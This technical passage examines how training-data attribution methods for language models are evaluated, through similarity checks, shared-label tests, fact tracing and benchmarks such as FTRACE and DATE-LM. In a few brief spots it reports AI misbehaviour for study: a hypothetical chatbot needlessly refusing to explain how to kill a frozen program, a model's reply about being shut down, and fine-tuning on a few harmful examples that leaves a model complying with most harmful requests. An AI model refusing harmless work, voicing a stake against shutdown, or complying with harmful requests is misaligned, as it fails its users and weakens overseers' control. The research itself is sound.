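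The table supports this argument less firmly than it seems to. Nematov and colleagues measured relevance on the photographs and correctness on the text messages, so they never showed high similarity and low correctness for the same explanations. They also give no relevance score for random examples, so it is hard to tell whether 0.52 is better than chance. The active domain figures fall as explanations get longer, even though longer explanations can only add examples, so Nematov and colleagues presumably divided by the number of places to fill. The figures can still be used to compare methods.

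AIDE filters out influential examples that differ too much in meaning from the test instance (Nematov, 2024, *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability*), so a high relevance score for AIDE would be partly circular.

### Comparing spans of text

Embedding a whole text can bury the part that matters. A restaurant review might praise the food and criticize the service, and a model asked about the service should rely mainly on a few of its words. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, therefore compare spans, which they embed by subtraction:

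emb(span) = emb(full text) − emb(text with the span masked).

Here emb is the final-layer state of a special token at the start of the text, used as a summary of the whole text. The difference captures what the span adds to that summary. The measure, semantic agreement, is the average cosine similarity between the test span and the top *K* training spans.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text encoder, to judge sentiment toward one aspect of a review at a time. The datasets were MAMS, which contains restaurant reviews, and Sentihood, which contains comments about neighborhoods. On 200 test cases from each, they compared influence functions with several methods based on gradient dot products. Some of these methods matched whole texts, some matched a training span to a whole test text, and others matched one span to another. The table gives results for the top ten examples, with cosines multiplied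 by 100 and label agreement in percent.

| Ranking method | MAMS, semantic | MAMS, label | Sentihood, semantic | Sentihood, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, whole texts | 14.2 | 21.6 | 4.7 | 53.0 |
| Influence, training span | 17.2 | 25.7 | 4.8 | 41.9 |
| Influence, span to span | 21.7 | 65.4 | 22.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient, whole texts | 15.9 | 38.2 | 3.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient, training span | 22.7 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 18.2 |
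| Gradient, span to span | 23.9 | 78.0 | 26.2 | 66.7 |

Matching span to span with gradients performed best on both measures and both datasets. Part of its lead in semantic agreement may arise because that measure gives higher scores to similar spans, which this method searches for.

Semantic agreement can also test the order of a ranking. If the most relevant examples come first, average agreement should fall as *K* grows. On MAMS, it fell from 23.9 to 21.3 for the best method as *K* increased from 10 to 100. For influence functions on whole texts, it rose slightly, from 14.2 to 14.7, which suggests that the closest examples were not near the top.

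The method in the fifth row had the second-highest semantic agreement on MAMS, but only 8.6% of its examples shared the test label. If the three sentiments were equally common, random picks would share it about 33% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that labels are too simple a standard and that semantic agreement matches human judgment better, but they report no human ratings. The same numbers would appear if spans on the right subject scored highly on semantic agreement despite having the wrong sentiment. On Sentihood, the method came last on both measures, so the measures conflicted on only one dataset.

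Their case study has a similar ambiguity. The test review praises the food and complains that the service suffers when the restaurant is crowded. The best method's top example calls the food mediocre and the service pretty good. Zhang and colleagues consider this example more closely related to the test review than the other methods' examples, and it does cover both subjects, but it reaches the opposite verdict on each.

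### When a high score misleads

A simplified encoder shows how a text can be on topic and still contradict the output. Suppose its embeddings have three entries, for service, food and positive sentiment. A classifier gives the first review below the label "positive", and a developer compares two training examples with that review.

| Review | Label | Embedding | Cosine with test review |
|---|---|---|---|
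| "The waiters were quick and friendly." (test) | Positive | (3, 0, 1) | – |
| "The waiters were slow and rude." | Negative | (3, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| "The pasta was wonderful." | Positive | (0, 3, 1) | 0.1 |

The check ranks the review of rude waiters far above the pasta review because this encoder gives topic three times the weight of sentiment. If we triple the last entry of each embedding to weight them equally, the cosine becomes 0 for the rude-waiter review and 0.5 for the pasta review. This change to the encoder reverses the ranking, even though the classifier and its training stay the same. The rude-waiter review might still belong in an explanation as a contrast, but offering it as the reason for "positive" would confuse a user.

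Another problem is that a separate encoder uses no information about the model. Like a comparison of raw inputs, it gives the same scores whichever model produced the output, so it would fail the model randomization test if used as a ranking method.

Embeddings from the model's own hidden states change with the model, but in a classifier they don't include the training label. A copy of the test photograph with the wrong label would therefore get a perfect similarity score.

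The formula doesn't penalize duplicates, whichever encoder is used, because it scores each example separately. A selection with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 averages 0.73. Replacing the second and third examples with copies of the first raises the average to 0.9, although the user now has one example to learn from instead of three. Using the best match instead of the average doesn't penalize the copies either.

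Distinguishability doesn't detect near-copies within an explanation, because it compares explanations for different test instances. If every test instance had its own five near-copies, the overlap between explanations would be zero. A developer can find these copies by also measuring how similar the selected examples are to one another.

### Similarity as provenance

Despite these weaknesses, the check has practical advantages. Comparing five examples with a test instance requires only six embeddings, whereas Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to estimate the influence of 100,000 documents on one response from a 1-billion-parameter model. Embedding similarity also works on unlabeled data. And users want to know whether an example concerns the same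 thing as the output, if only to decide whether to read it.

Similarity in the model's own hidden states also has some experimental support. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 20 harmful examples among 250, ranking by similarity put a harmful example first 98% of the time for Llama 2, compared with 7% for the best of three gradient-based methods. On a task with ten kinds of sentence transformation, it put an example of the right kind first every time, compared with 39% for the best gradient-based method. Li and colleagues assume that the influential examples are those of the same kind as the test instance. That assumption favors a similarity measure, so the results are better evidence that it finds similar examples than that it finds the examples that caused the output.

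A developer can report which training texts are similar to an output without claiming that they caused it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* for Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs designed to be interpretable. To let users ask where an output comes from, they identify the training texts that the model represents most similarly to it. They call this representational provenance and state that they do not claim training influence.

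Their standard for a meaningful answer is that the scores reflect the model's actual representation rather than an outside metric. Scores computed from embeddings meet this standard by construction if the embeddings come from the same encoder that feeds the model's predictions. The user then learns that the model represents these texts similarly, which may be enough for someone who wants sources to read and verify.

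Madsen and colleagues' system doesn't meet this standard. Its index covers about 11 billion chunks of training text, but the embeddings come from a model other than Steerling, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. They already had these embeddings from labeling the training data with concepts. Indexing Steerling's own states would have meant running the finished model over the whole corpus.

Searching the index starts by averaging Steerling's internal states over a chunk of output. A small neural network then translates the average into the other model's embedding space. The index takes up 808 gigabytes even with heavy compression. In a test that used 1,000 chunks from the index as queries, the search returned the same chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows the compressed search works, but it doesn't test the translation from Steerling's states, because the queries were already in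 the index's embedding space.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two spaces and describe the system as approximate semantic retrieval. They also call it a scalable proxy for influence, which is a stronger claim than provenance. For that claim to hold, similar texts would generally have to be influential, but Schoenegger and Roth found a negligible correlation between embedding-based and gradient-based rankings.

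## Why shared labels fail as a check on generated text

A shared-label check needs no encoder, but a language model's answer seldom comes with a label. Schoenegger and Roth object that the identical class test does not suit text generation because it relies on class labels. For the same reason, they had to remove the classification-only parts of AIDE, which groups training examples partly by label, when they applied it to open-ended instruction data.

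### What the test takes for granted

Free text meets none of the conditions that Hanawa and colleagues' label tests rely on. When they test a model on CIFAR-10, there are ten possible outputs, every image has exactly one correct output, and the training set has many images for each. Their subclass test also needs subclasses that do not overlap and that together cover all the data.

A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token answers. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the examples in any training set, so a long answer will rarely match a training text word for word. Short answers match more often, but such a match is little evidence that the training example explains the output, since thousands of examples may answer "Yes" to unrelated questions.

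An answer can also have many equally good wordings. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" give the same answer, but an exact-match test treats them as three labels. A developer can merge them, but must then decide whether "Canberra, though many people guess Sydney" belongs in the same group.

An answer also has several properties at once. A chatbot might explain in friendly Spanish how to make lentil soup, using numbered steps and claiming that red lentils need no soaking. The topic, tone, language, format and factual claim may each come from different training examples. Berdoz and colleagues argue that open-ended generation has no tractable ground truth for attribution, because a text can combine facts, style and composition in a way that matches no single training example. They controlled this in their experiments by training one model on Wikipedia abstracts, which have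 a mostly uniform style, and another on literary works, where style varies by author. A developer explaining an existing chatbot's answer cannot choose its training data in this way.

Finally, a ranking method can pass the shared-label test only if some training example has the right label. A classifier meets this condition because it predicts only labels that appear in its training data. But a chatbot may write a sentence that no training text contains, and then every ranking method, however good, fails an exact-match test.

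### The pass rate depends on the grouping

One remedy is to sort answers into broader groups and use those as labels, but the result then depends heavily on which groups the developer picks.

As an illustration, suppose a chatbot's training set has 10,000 distinct answers, with 9,800 in English and 20 in each of ten other languages. The answers are spread evenly over 50 topics, and 40% are paragraphs, 30% lists, 20% code and 10% short phrases. The test outputs have the same mix but new wording. If group *c* makes up a share *p*_c of the answers, a randomly chosen training example passes the shared-label check with probability Σ *p*_c².

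| Label | Calculation | Random pick passes | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98² + 10 × 0.002² | 96% | 100% |
| Format | 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 30% | 100% |
| Topic | 50 × 0.02² | 2% | 100% |
| Exact text | No matches exist | 0% | 0% |

With *C* groups of equal size, the formula gives 1/*C*, the usual baseline for the identical class test. In classification the dataset fixes *C*, but for generated text the developer chooses it. Reporting the baseline would keep readers from overrating a score of 97% on language. It would not settle whether topic or format is the right label, and that choice can change which ranking method scores highest.

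For example, a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool sweater, and it replies in English with a numbered list. Three ranking methods each put a different training answer first.

| Top-ranked training answer | Language | Topic | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paragraph on getting ink out of wool | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| English numbered list on resetting a router | Pass | Fail | Pass |
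| French numbered list on red wine stains | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Each method fails under one of the three labels and passes under the other two. Any of the three developers could pick a label that favors their own method and give a plausible reason for it.

Real gradients show a similar conflict. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple-choice letters and JSON. The benchmarks covered subjects including trivia, school mathematics and code. They averaged the gradient cosines between the resulting datasets and corrected for noise in the individual gradients. Across eight models, different benchmarks with the same kind of answer format had a cosine near 0.4, while the same benchmark in different kinds of format had a cosine near 0. On these data, a shared-label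 test would probably make gradient cosine look good if the labels were answer formats and useless if they were benchmarks.

### Treating each token as a label

A language model is in one sense a classifier, because it picks one token from a fixed vocabulary at each position. A developer could therefore treat every token as a label and count how many the test output shares with a training text, but common words would supply most of the matches.

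Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, and take two unrelated answers of 200 tokens. Each contains "the" about ten times, which gives about 100 matching pairs. A name that appears once in each answer gives one matching pair, so "the" gets about 100 times the weight of the word that might show a real connection. Nearly all texts of this length would also pass a pass-or-fail version of the check, because more than 99.9% of them would contain "the" if tokens occurred independently.

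Ignoring common words can remove a word that matters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on pretraining data and used BM25 as a baseline. BM25 searches normally discard common words, but the researchers kept them because some of their test sentences differ only in a word such as a negation. Giving rare words more weight is a better solution, but BM25 already does this, so the check would then measure word overlap.

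Token labels are more useful inside a ranking method. Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *For-Value*, extend the last-layer identity for classifiers to generated text. Their score is

Σ (*r*ₖ · *r*′ₗ)(*h*ₖ · *h*′ₗ),

summed over every token *k* of one answer and every token *l* of the other. Here *r* is the error vector for a token and *h* is the hidden state that the model used to predict it. Because confident predictions have short error vectors, easy words count for little. In a similar spirit, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution improves when a document's score combines only its highest-scoring tokens.

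A count of shared tokens has no such weights. A developer could take the weights from the model's errors, but the check would then largely repeat what a gradient-based ranking method already computed.

### Datasets built to have classes

The main workaround is to build a dataset in which generated text has classes. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this to evaluate its fast approximation of influence functions. It builds three text datasets, each with ten classes of 100 examples, 90 for training and 10 for testing. In the first, the model transforms a sentence, for instance by reversing its words or removing its vowels. The other two contain the same ten types of arithmetic word problem, one with a reasoning step in the answers and one without.

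The experiments used Llama-2-13B-chat, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Two measures, AUC and recall, were used to test how well a ranking method separated training examples of the same class as a test example from the rest. AUC is the probability that a random training example from the same class ranks above a random one from another class, so chance is 0.5. Recall is the share of the top 90 training examples that belong to the same class, and chance is 0.1.

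| Dataset | Gradient dot product: AUC | Gradient dot product: recall | DataInf: AUC | DataInf: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.999 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Math, no reasoning | 0.770 | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Math, with reasoning | 0.772 | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

Li and colleagues reused the sentence transformations and the math problems with reasoning, and added Emotion, a set of 1,000 sentences that the model must sort into five emotions. They also included representation similarity, which compares last-token embeddings. The table shows how often the top-ranked example had the right class, followed by recall, both in percent. Chance is 20% for Emotion and 10% for the other two datasets.

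| Dataset | Model | Gradient dot product | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Llama 2 7B | 26.7 / 23.3 | 33.2 / 27.5 | 88.5 / 48.0 |
| Emotion | Mistral 7B | 43.8 / 26.1 | 35.5 / 25.1 | 92.2 / 72.9 |
| Sentence transformations | Llama 2 7B | 14.0 / 12.6 | 39.0 / 24.4 | 100 / 98.3 |
| Sentence transformations | Mistral 7B | 54.0 / 28.2 | 32.0 / 21.1 | 100 / 98.8 |
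| Math | Llama 2 7B | 98.0 / 85.1 | 99.0 / 85.2 | 100 / 100 |
| Math | Mistral 7B | 94.0 / 74.9 | 96.0 / 68.0 | 100 / 100 |

Representation similarity did best in every comparison, but the two papers report very different results for the gradient-based methods. On sentence transformations, DataInf's recall was 99.7% in Kwon and colleagues' paper and at most 24.4% in Li and colleagues'. The gradient dot product did well on sentences and badly on math in Kwon and colleagues' paper, and the reverse in Li and colleagues'.

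Neither paper explains the gap. Li and colleagues used smaller models, fewer trainable parameters and shorter training than Kwon and colleagues. They also describe the most influential examples as those with the largest absolute scores, which can include opposing examples, while Kwon and colleagues count only supporting ones. The same method on the same classes can score near the maximum or near chance, so one such result is weak evidence about the method in general.

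Researchers have kept using these tasks. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) adopts the ten-class design, and Deng and colleagues run all three text tasks. On Llama-2-13B-chat, their method reaches a recall of 1.000 on each task and DataInf reaches at least 0.996, so the tasks barely distinguish the two methods.

Deng and colleagues' embedding baseline contradicts Li and colleagues' result for representation similarity, with a recall of only 0.27 to 0.56 on Llama-2-13B-chat and 0.15 to 0.20 on a smaller Qwen model. The baseline is Deng and colleagues' formula without the error vectors, so it sums hidden states over all the answer's tokens, whereas Li and colleagues compare only the last token's. Deng and colleagues also use the pretrained model, while Li and colleagues use a fine-tuned one.

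### Whether success on templates carries over

Examples in the same class of these datasets share far more than open-ended answers on the same subject normally do. Every savings problem asks how much Jake will have after a number of weeks, and only the two numbers change, so two such questions share 12 of their 14 words. For the sentence transformations, Kwon and colleagues added a different chatbot name to the prompts in each class to help the model learn. A text search for that name would find the whole class without using the model. Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared their methods with word overlap, so it is unclear how much of their success depends on anything beyond it.

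The classes also don't always reflect how a problem is solved. The problems about Jake's savings, Emily's reading hours and the area of a garden belong to three classes, but all three require multiplying two numbers. A reading problem could easily have helped the model learn to solve a savings problem, but choosing it as an explanation would fail the class test.

Class detection can work well even when the model often answers wrongly. After fine-tuning, Kwon and colleagues' model got 35% of the sentence transformations right, 20% of the math problems without reasoning, and 31% of the math problems with reasoning. Their scores use the loss on the dataset's target answer, so they don't explain the model's output when it is wrong. A developer who wanted to know why the model gave Jake the wrong total would learn only which training examples bear on the correct total.

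A more basic problem is that scores can pass a shared-label check before the model has learned from the examples. Deng and colleagues compute their scores on the pretrained model, before fine-tuning on any of these examples, and still detect the classes almost perfectly. Such scores cannot show that the examples shaped an answer, though they may predict which examples would help the model, which is what Deng and colleagues want for choosing training data.

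Kim and colleagues' experiment, though limited to question answering in English, gives good reason to expect class detection to get worse without templates, when members of a class differ in form. In a templated dataset, examples that share a task also tend to share a format, so a method that matches examples by format can appear to match them by task. When Kim and colleagues separated the two, gradients tracked format. They saw the same tendency in data that other researchers had selected with LESS, a gradient-based method, to prepare models for three benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the full pool, though matching a benchmark's format can itself improve scores.

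The Emotion dataset is the closest of these to ordinary writing, because its sentences follow no template. With Llama 2, representation similarity had a recall of 48% on Emotion, compared with at least 98% on the templated datasets. But the model still outputs one of five emotions, so this is a classification task.

There is some evidence that the classes matter for training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method ranked highly. On Emotion and the sentence transformations, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models than those chosen by gradient-based methods. This supports using same-class examples to teach a task, but doesn't show which examples led to a particular answer. Kwon and colleagues call shared class a proxy and note the lack of quantitative measures of how useful influence scores are.

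### Where generated text has a real category

A label check can be useful on generated text when the user's question is about a category, so Schoenegger and Roth's objection goes too far if it rules out every such check. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, the user will want to know why it refused. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize however they are worded, and a training set can contain many of them. It would be surprising if the training examples selected as an explanation included no refusals, so the label check is a reasonable first filter. But it would also pass a refusal to give medical advice, which does little to explain why the word "kill" led the chatbot to refuse.

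A shared label is a better check when an experiment shows that the category affects the model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on data with 20 harmful examples among 250, it complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone. The harmful examples as a group clearly caused the difference, so it is fair to expect a ranking method to find them.

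In this setting, the label check exposed a failure of the gradient dot product. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the method ranked a harmful one first 95% of the time, and that result alone would have made it look reliable. When only 8% of the examples were harmful, it ranked a harmful one first 0.1% of the time, far worse than random selection.

Checking against a real category can also catch mistakes that a similarity check would miss. A refusal of a toxic request is close in subject to a toxic answer but belongs to the opposite category. When *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) added safe examples of this kind to a toxicity-filtering task, attribution methods performed substantially worse.

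An example without the label may be relevant even when the category is well defined. Sindlinger and colleagues require a property that they can filter out of the training data and that plausibly depends on specific examples, but they find that influential examples do not always have the property. They cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. Models still learned the construction from related phrases, which a label check for that construction would reject.

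## Using stated facts in place of labels

When a model answers a factual question, the fact can replace the label. A training text counts as relevant if it states the fact or entails it, meaning the fact must be true if the text is. This solves the problem of wording, since "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" both express the same subject, relation and object (Australia, capital, Canberra). In the Canberra example, the sentence about Parliament passes this check, but the sentence about Ankara fails, even though it was the only one whose removal changed the answer.

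Fact tracing is the search for training texts that state a given fact. Several groups have compared the texts it finds with the texts that change a model's answers, and the two sets often differ.

### How FTRACE supplies the labels

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing, which means finding the training texts from which a model learned a fact. Because nobody can say which sentences in a huge pretraining corpus those are, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on sentences annotated with the facts they state. They kept only the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward. The sentences that state such a fact are its proponents, and the model presumably learned the fact from them.

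In the main version, FTRACE-TREx, the sentences come from Wikipedia abstracts. Each of the roughly 1.56 million training examples is a sentence with the subject or object of a fact masked, and the model has to fill it in. The test prompts follow short templates, such as "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___". Each prompt has 83 proponents on average, counting each masked version of a sentence separately.

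Computing gradients for all these examples would have taken too much computation, so the methods based on gradients and hidden states ranked only a few hundred candidates per test instance. The candidates included every proponent, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples.

The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. If *r*_q is the rank of the first proponent for test instance *q*, and *Q* is the set of test instances, then

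MRR = (1/|*Q*|) Σ 1/*r*_q.

If the first proponents for three queries are at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. Only the first proponent counts, so a selection with one proponent at the top and nine non-proponents below it gets a perfect score.

BM25 scored 0.78 without tuning. Similarity in the fine-tuned model's hidden states scored 0.64. TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products (here, cosines) from several points in training, scored 0.49. The setup favored the latter two methods because they ranked fewer candidates, which can only raise a score, while BM25's score was exact.

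Akyürek and colleagues suspected two causes. The first is that prompts and proponents share many words, which favors BM25. The second, which they call saturation, is that the model may have been close to the right answer before fine-tuning because it was pretrained on Wikipedia. That would leave little signal in the gradients.

A second version, FTRACE-Synth, was designed to avoid both problems. It covers about 5,000 invented entities, each with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a prompt and its proponents often use different words. TracIn scored 1.00, hidden-state similarity 0.996 and BM25 0.88. This time the small candidate sets favored TracIn and hidden-state similarity, so their lead is less certain than BM25's was. Because FTRACE-Synth changed the wording and removed saturation together, its results can't show how much each change contributed to reversing BM25's earlier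 lead.

### Removing the texts and retraining

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested their own ranking method, also called TRAK, on FTRACE-TREx with a smaller model of 300 million parameters. TRAK uses gradients of the log-odds of the correct answer instead of gradients of the loss. The log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct answer. TRAK compresses these gradients with random projections, corrects them with a matrix used in place of the Hessian, and averages the scores over several trained models. TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25.

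They then checked whether the model had learned the facts from the proponents. They picked 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning. For TRAK and for BM25, they pooled the 500 top-ranked examples for each fact, deleted them from the training set and fine-tuned the pretrained model again. In a third condition, they deleted all the proponents instead. The results are averages over eight models.

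| Examples deleted | Number deleted | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 per fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 per fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All proponents | 10,780 | 12% |

Accuracy on these facts was 100% before the deletions, by construction. After training without any annotated statements of the facts, the model still got 88% of them right. The third condition deleted fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap between its result and TRAK's. The number of deletions cannot explain why removing BM25's choices had so little effect, since BM25's list was slightly longer than TRAK's.

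Park and colleagues suggest that some annotations may be wrong, though they doubt that errors alone could produce such a large difference. The model may also combine facts. "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" together imply that the largest pyramid is in Egypt, but FTRACE counts neither as a proponent. Or the model may learn from the form of a sentence. A text saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it predict that a person from Korea is Korean.

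Saturation could also be a factor. If the model had already learned the answers in pretraining, fine-tuning may mainly have taught it how to respond to this kind of prompt, and many sentences about other facts could have taught that equally well.

Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low MRR is an artifact of the benchmark. They distinguish fact tracing from behavior tracing, the search for the data that caused an output. The experiment supports that distinction well, but it doesn't show that TRAK found all the data that mattered, because the model still gave 66% of the answers without the training examples TRAK chose.

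The size of TRAK's effect also depends on implementation. In a similar removal experiment on FTRACE-TREx, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that removing the examples selected by a standard version of TRAK lowered accuracy by only 8% at the largest number of deletions. The standard version multiplies each training example's score by about 1 − *p*, which brings the log-odds gradients back toward those of the usual loss. This factor shrinks the scores of texts that the model already predicts confidently, even if they state the fact. Without the factor, accuracy fell by 40%.

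### The same split in pretraining

Chang and colleagues found the same split when they traced facts to the pretraining data of their 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that it isn't specific to fine-tuning on one narrow dataset. Their ranking method, TrackStar, compares gradients by cosine similarity, giving less weight to directions shared by all prompts with the same template. They applied it to 5,415 facts, searching first 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then all 365 million passages of the model's training corpus.

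Repeating the pretraining without the top-ranked texts would have taken far too much computation, so the researchers used a substitute called a tail-patch. For each of the top ten texts, they trained the finished model for one more step on that text alone and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The tail-patch score is the average of these ten changes.

| Texts ranked by | Wikipedia: MRR | Wikipedia: tail-patch | Training corpus: MRR | Training corpus: tail-patch |
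|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (a separate encoder) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the answer. Even the Wikipedia sentences annotated as stating the fact had a tail-patch score of only +0.52%. The training corpus has no annotations, so another language model classified passages by whether they entailed the fact. A manual check found that about 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected were misclassified, too few to explain such large gaps.

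The tail-patch test favors gradient-based methods more than removal and retraining does, because it measures the effect of one extra training step, which is almost exactly what a gradient dot product predicts. A sentence that the model already predicts well also has a small gradient, so one more step on it changes little, even if similar sentences originally taught the model the fact. Gradient-based methods can still score poorly. The plain dot product scored only +0.04% on the training corpus, where methods that do not normalize for gradient magnitude often return long, irrelevant passages.

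These experiments also show how much small candidate sets can inflate a method's score. With 300 distractors per fact, as in the earlier experiments, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001.

The two senses of relevance overlap more as models improve. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and TrackStar's MRR rose with both model size and the amount of training. They infer that more capable models rely more on texts that state the facts. The overlap was still far from complete, since even for the largest model TrackStar's texts had more effect than the annotated sentences. Three models trained on the same corpus are also weak evidence of what much larger models do.

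### Influential texts that don't state the fact

For facts of medium frequency, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten texts entailed the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of the name of one of the fact's two entities. Some of the rest gave the model a basis for guessing. For a prompt about a man's native language, the top text said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely. Others seem to have raised a word's probability in general. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model wrongly answered English, and one of the top texts was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English".

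Sindlinger and colleagues found even fewer direct statements in a more controlled experiment. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that named both entities of a fact. If one entity was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. They looked at the facts that only the first model got right, where the removed sentences should have mattered most. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% named just one of the two entities and 19% named both.

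This pattern arises partly because far more sentences name one entity than name both. Errors in the estimates may also contribute. About 22% of the sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to length normalization, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight.

A text can also state the fact and have almost no influence. Grosse and colleagues found that influence drops to near zero when a training text contains the key phrases in the opposite order. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", a training text that reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia" may have contributed very little, although a check for stated facts would count it. Grosse and colleagues also found that influential texts share more abstract features with the output as models grow, as in the science-fiction scene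 that influenced the larger model's reply about being shut down. A check for stated facts is even more likely to miss an abstract theme like that.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, texts that support a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. As the title indicates, reasoning depends on procedural knowledge, which comes from texts that show how to do something. Such a text can help with a problem without containing its answer.

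### Related texts that contradict the fact

A text on the right subject may be no use, even to someone who only wants sources. In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) distinguish texts that support a claim from texts that are merely relevant to it. One of their test claims is that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's first result gives the figure as over 221 million, which supports the claim. The second gives over 95 million, which they count as a contradiction, and the third is about sales of a video game series.

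The FASTTRACK method first groups the training texts by embedding similarity and has a language model assign keywords to each group. For a given claim, it finds the groups with matching keywords, then asks the language model whether each text in them supports the claim.

The comparison used F1, which combines the share of returned texts that are correct with the share of correct texts returned. FASTTRACK scored 0.72, BM25 0.40 and TracIn 0.02 on a 10,000-example version of FTRACE-TREx. FASTTRACK scored 0.91 and BM25 0.55 on VitaminC, a dataset of Wikipedia revisions in which one version of a passage supports a claim and another refutes it.

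GPT-4, the judge, also makes mistakes. It rejected texts about the premier of Taiwan because it didn't connect that title with "President of the Executive Yuan", another name for the same office. It also accepted a report of 182 COVID-19 cases in Kerala on March 28 as proof that there had been more than 20 by March 14.

A judge of this kind improves the fact label because it can recognize texts that support a claim in different words and reject texts that contradict it in similar words. But it doesn't make the label a better measure of influence. FASTTRACK doesn't use the model whose output needs explaining, so it would return the same texts for any model that made the same claim.

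### Breaking the word overlap

Jiao and colleagues attribute BM25's success on FTRACE to shared wording, and they designed the factual part of their DATE-LM benchmark to prevent this. They chose 20 entities that answer factual prompts and, in half of the training examples for each, replaced the true answer with a false one. For example, they replaced Italy with Canada, so the training data stated that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. A model fine-tuned on this data might then complete "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of "Italy". They kept the prompts that produced the swapped answer in all five runs and scored each method on how well it found the training examples behind the swap.

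The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its results on a version of FTRACE. Recall@50 measures how many of the relevant examples appear in the top 50. In a further experiment, Jiao and colleagues deleted the top ten examples for each entity and retrained the model. The last column gives the share of test prompts that still produced the swapped answer, so lower is better.

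| Ranking method | FTRACE: MRR | Swapped answers: MRR | Swapped answers: recall@50 | Swaps left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.500 | 0.965 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | 0.303 | 0.226 | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.465 | 0.970 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.010 | 0.991 | 0.491 | 23.0% |

BM25 led easily on FTRACE but fell behind most of the other methods on the swapped answers. On this model, representation similarity almost tied with gradient cosine, and the gradient dot product did far worse than BM25, so Jiao and colleagues overstate the swapped-answer results when they describe them as a consistent win for attribution methods over the baselines. Their claim fits a smaller model, Pythia-1B, better, since every gradient-based method had a recall of at least 0.465 on it, compared with 0.376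 for representation similarity and 0.305 for BM25.

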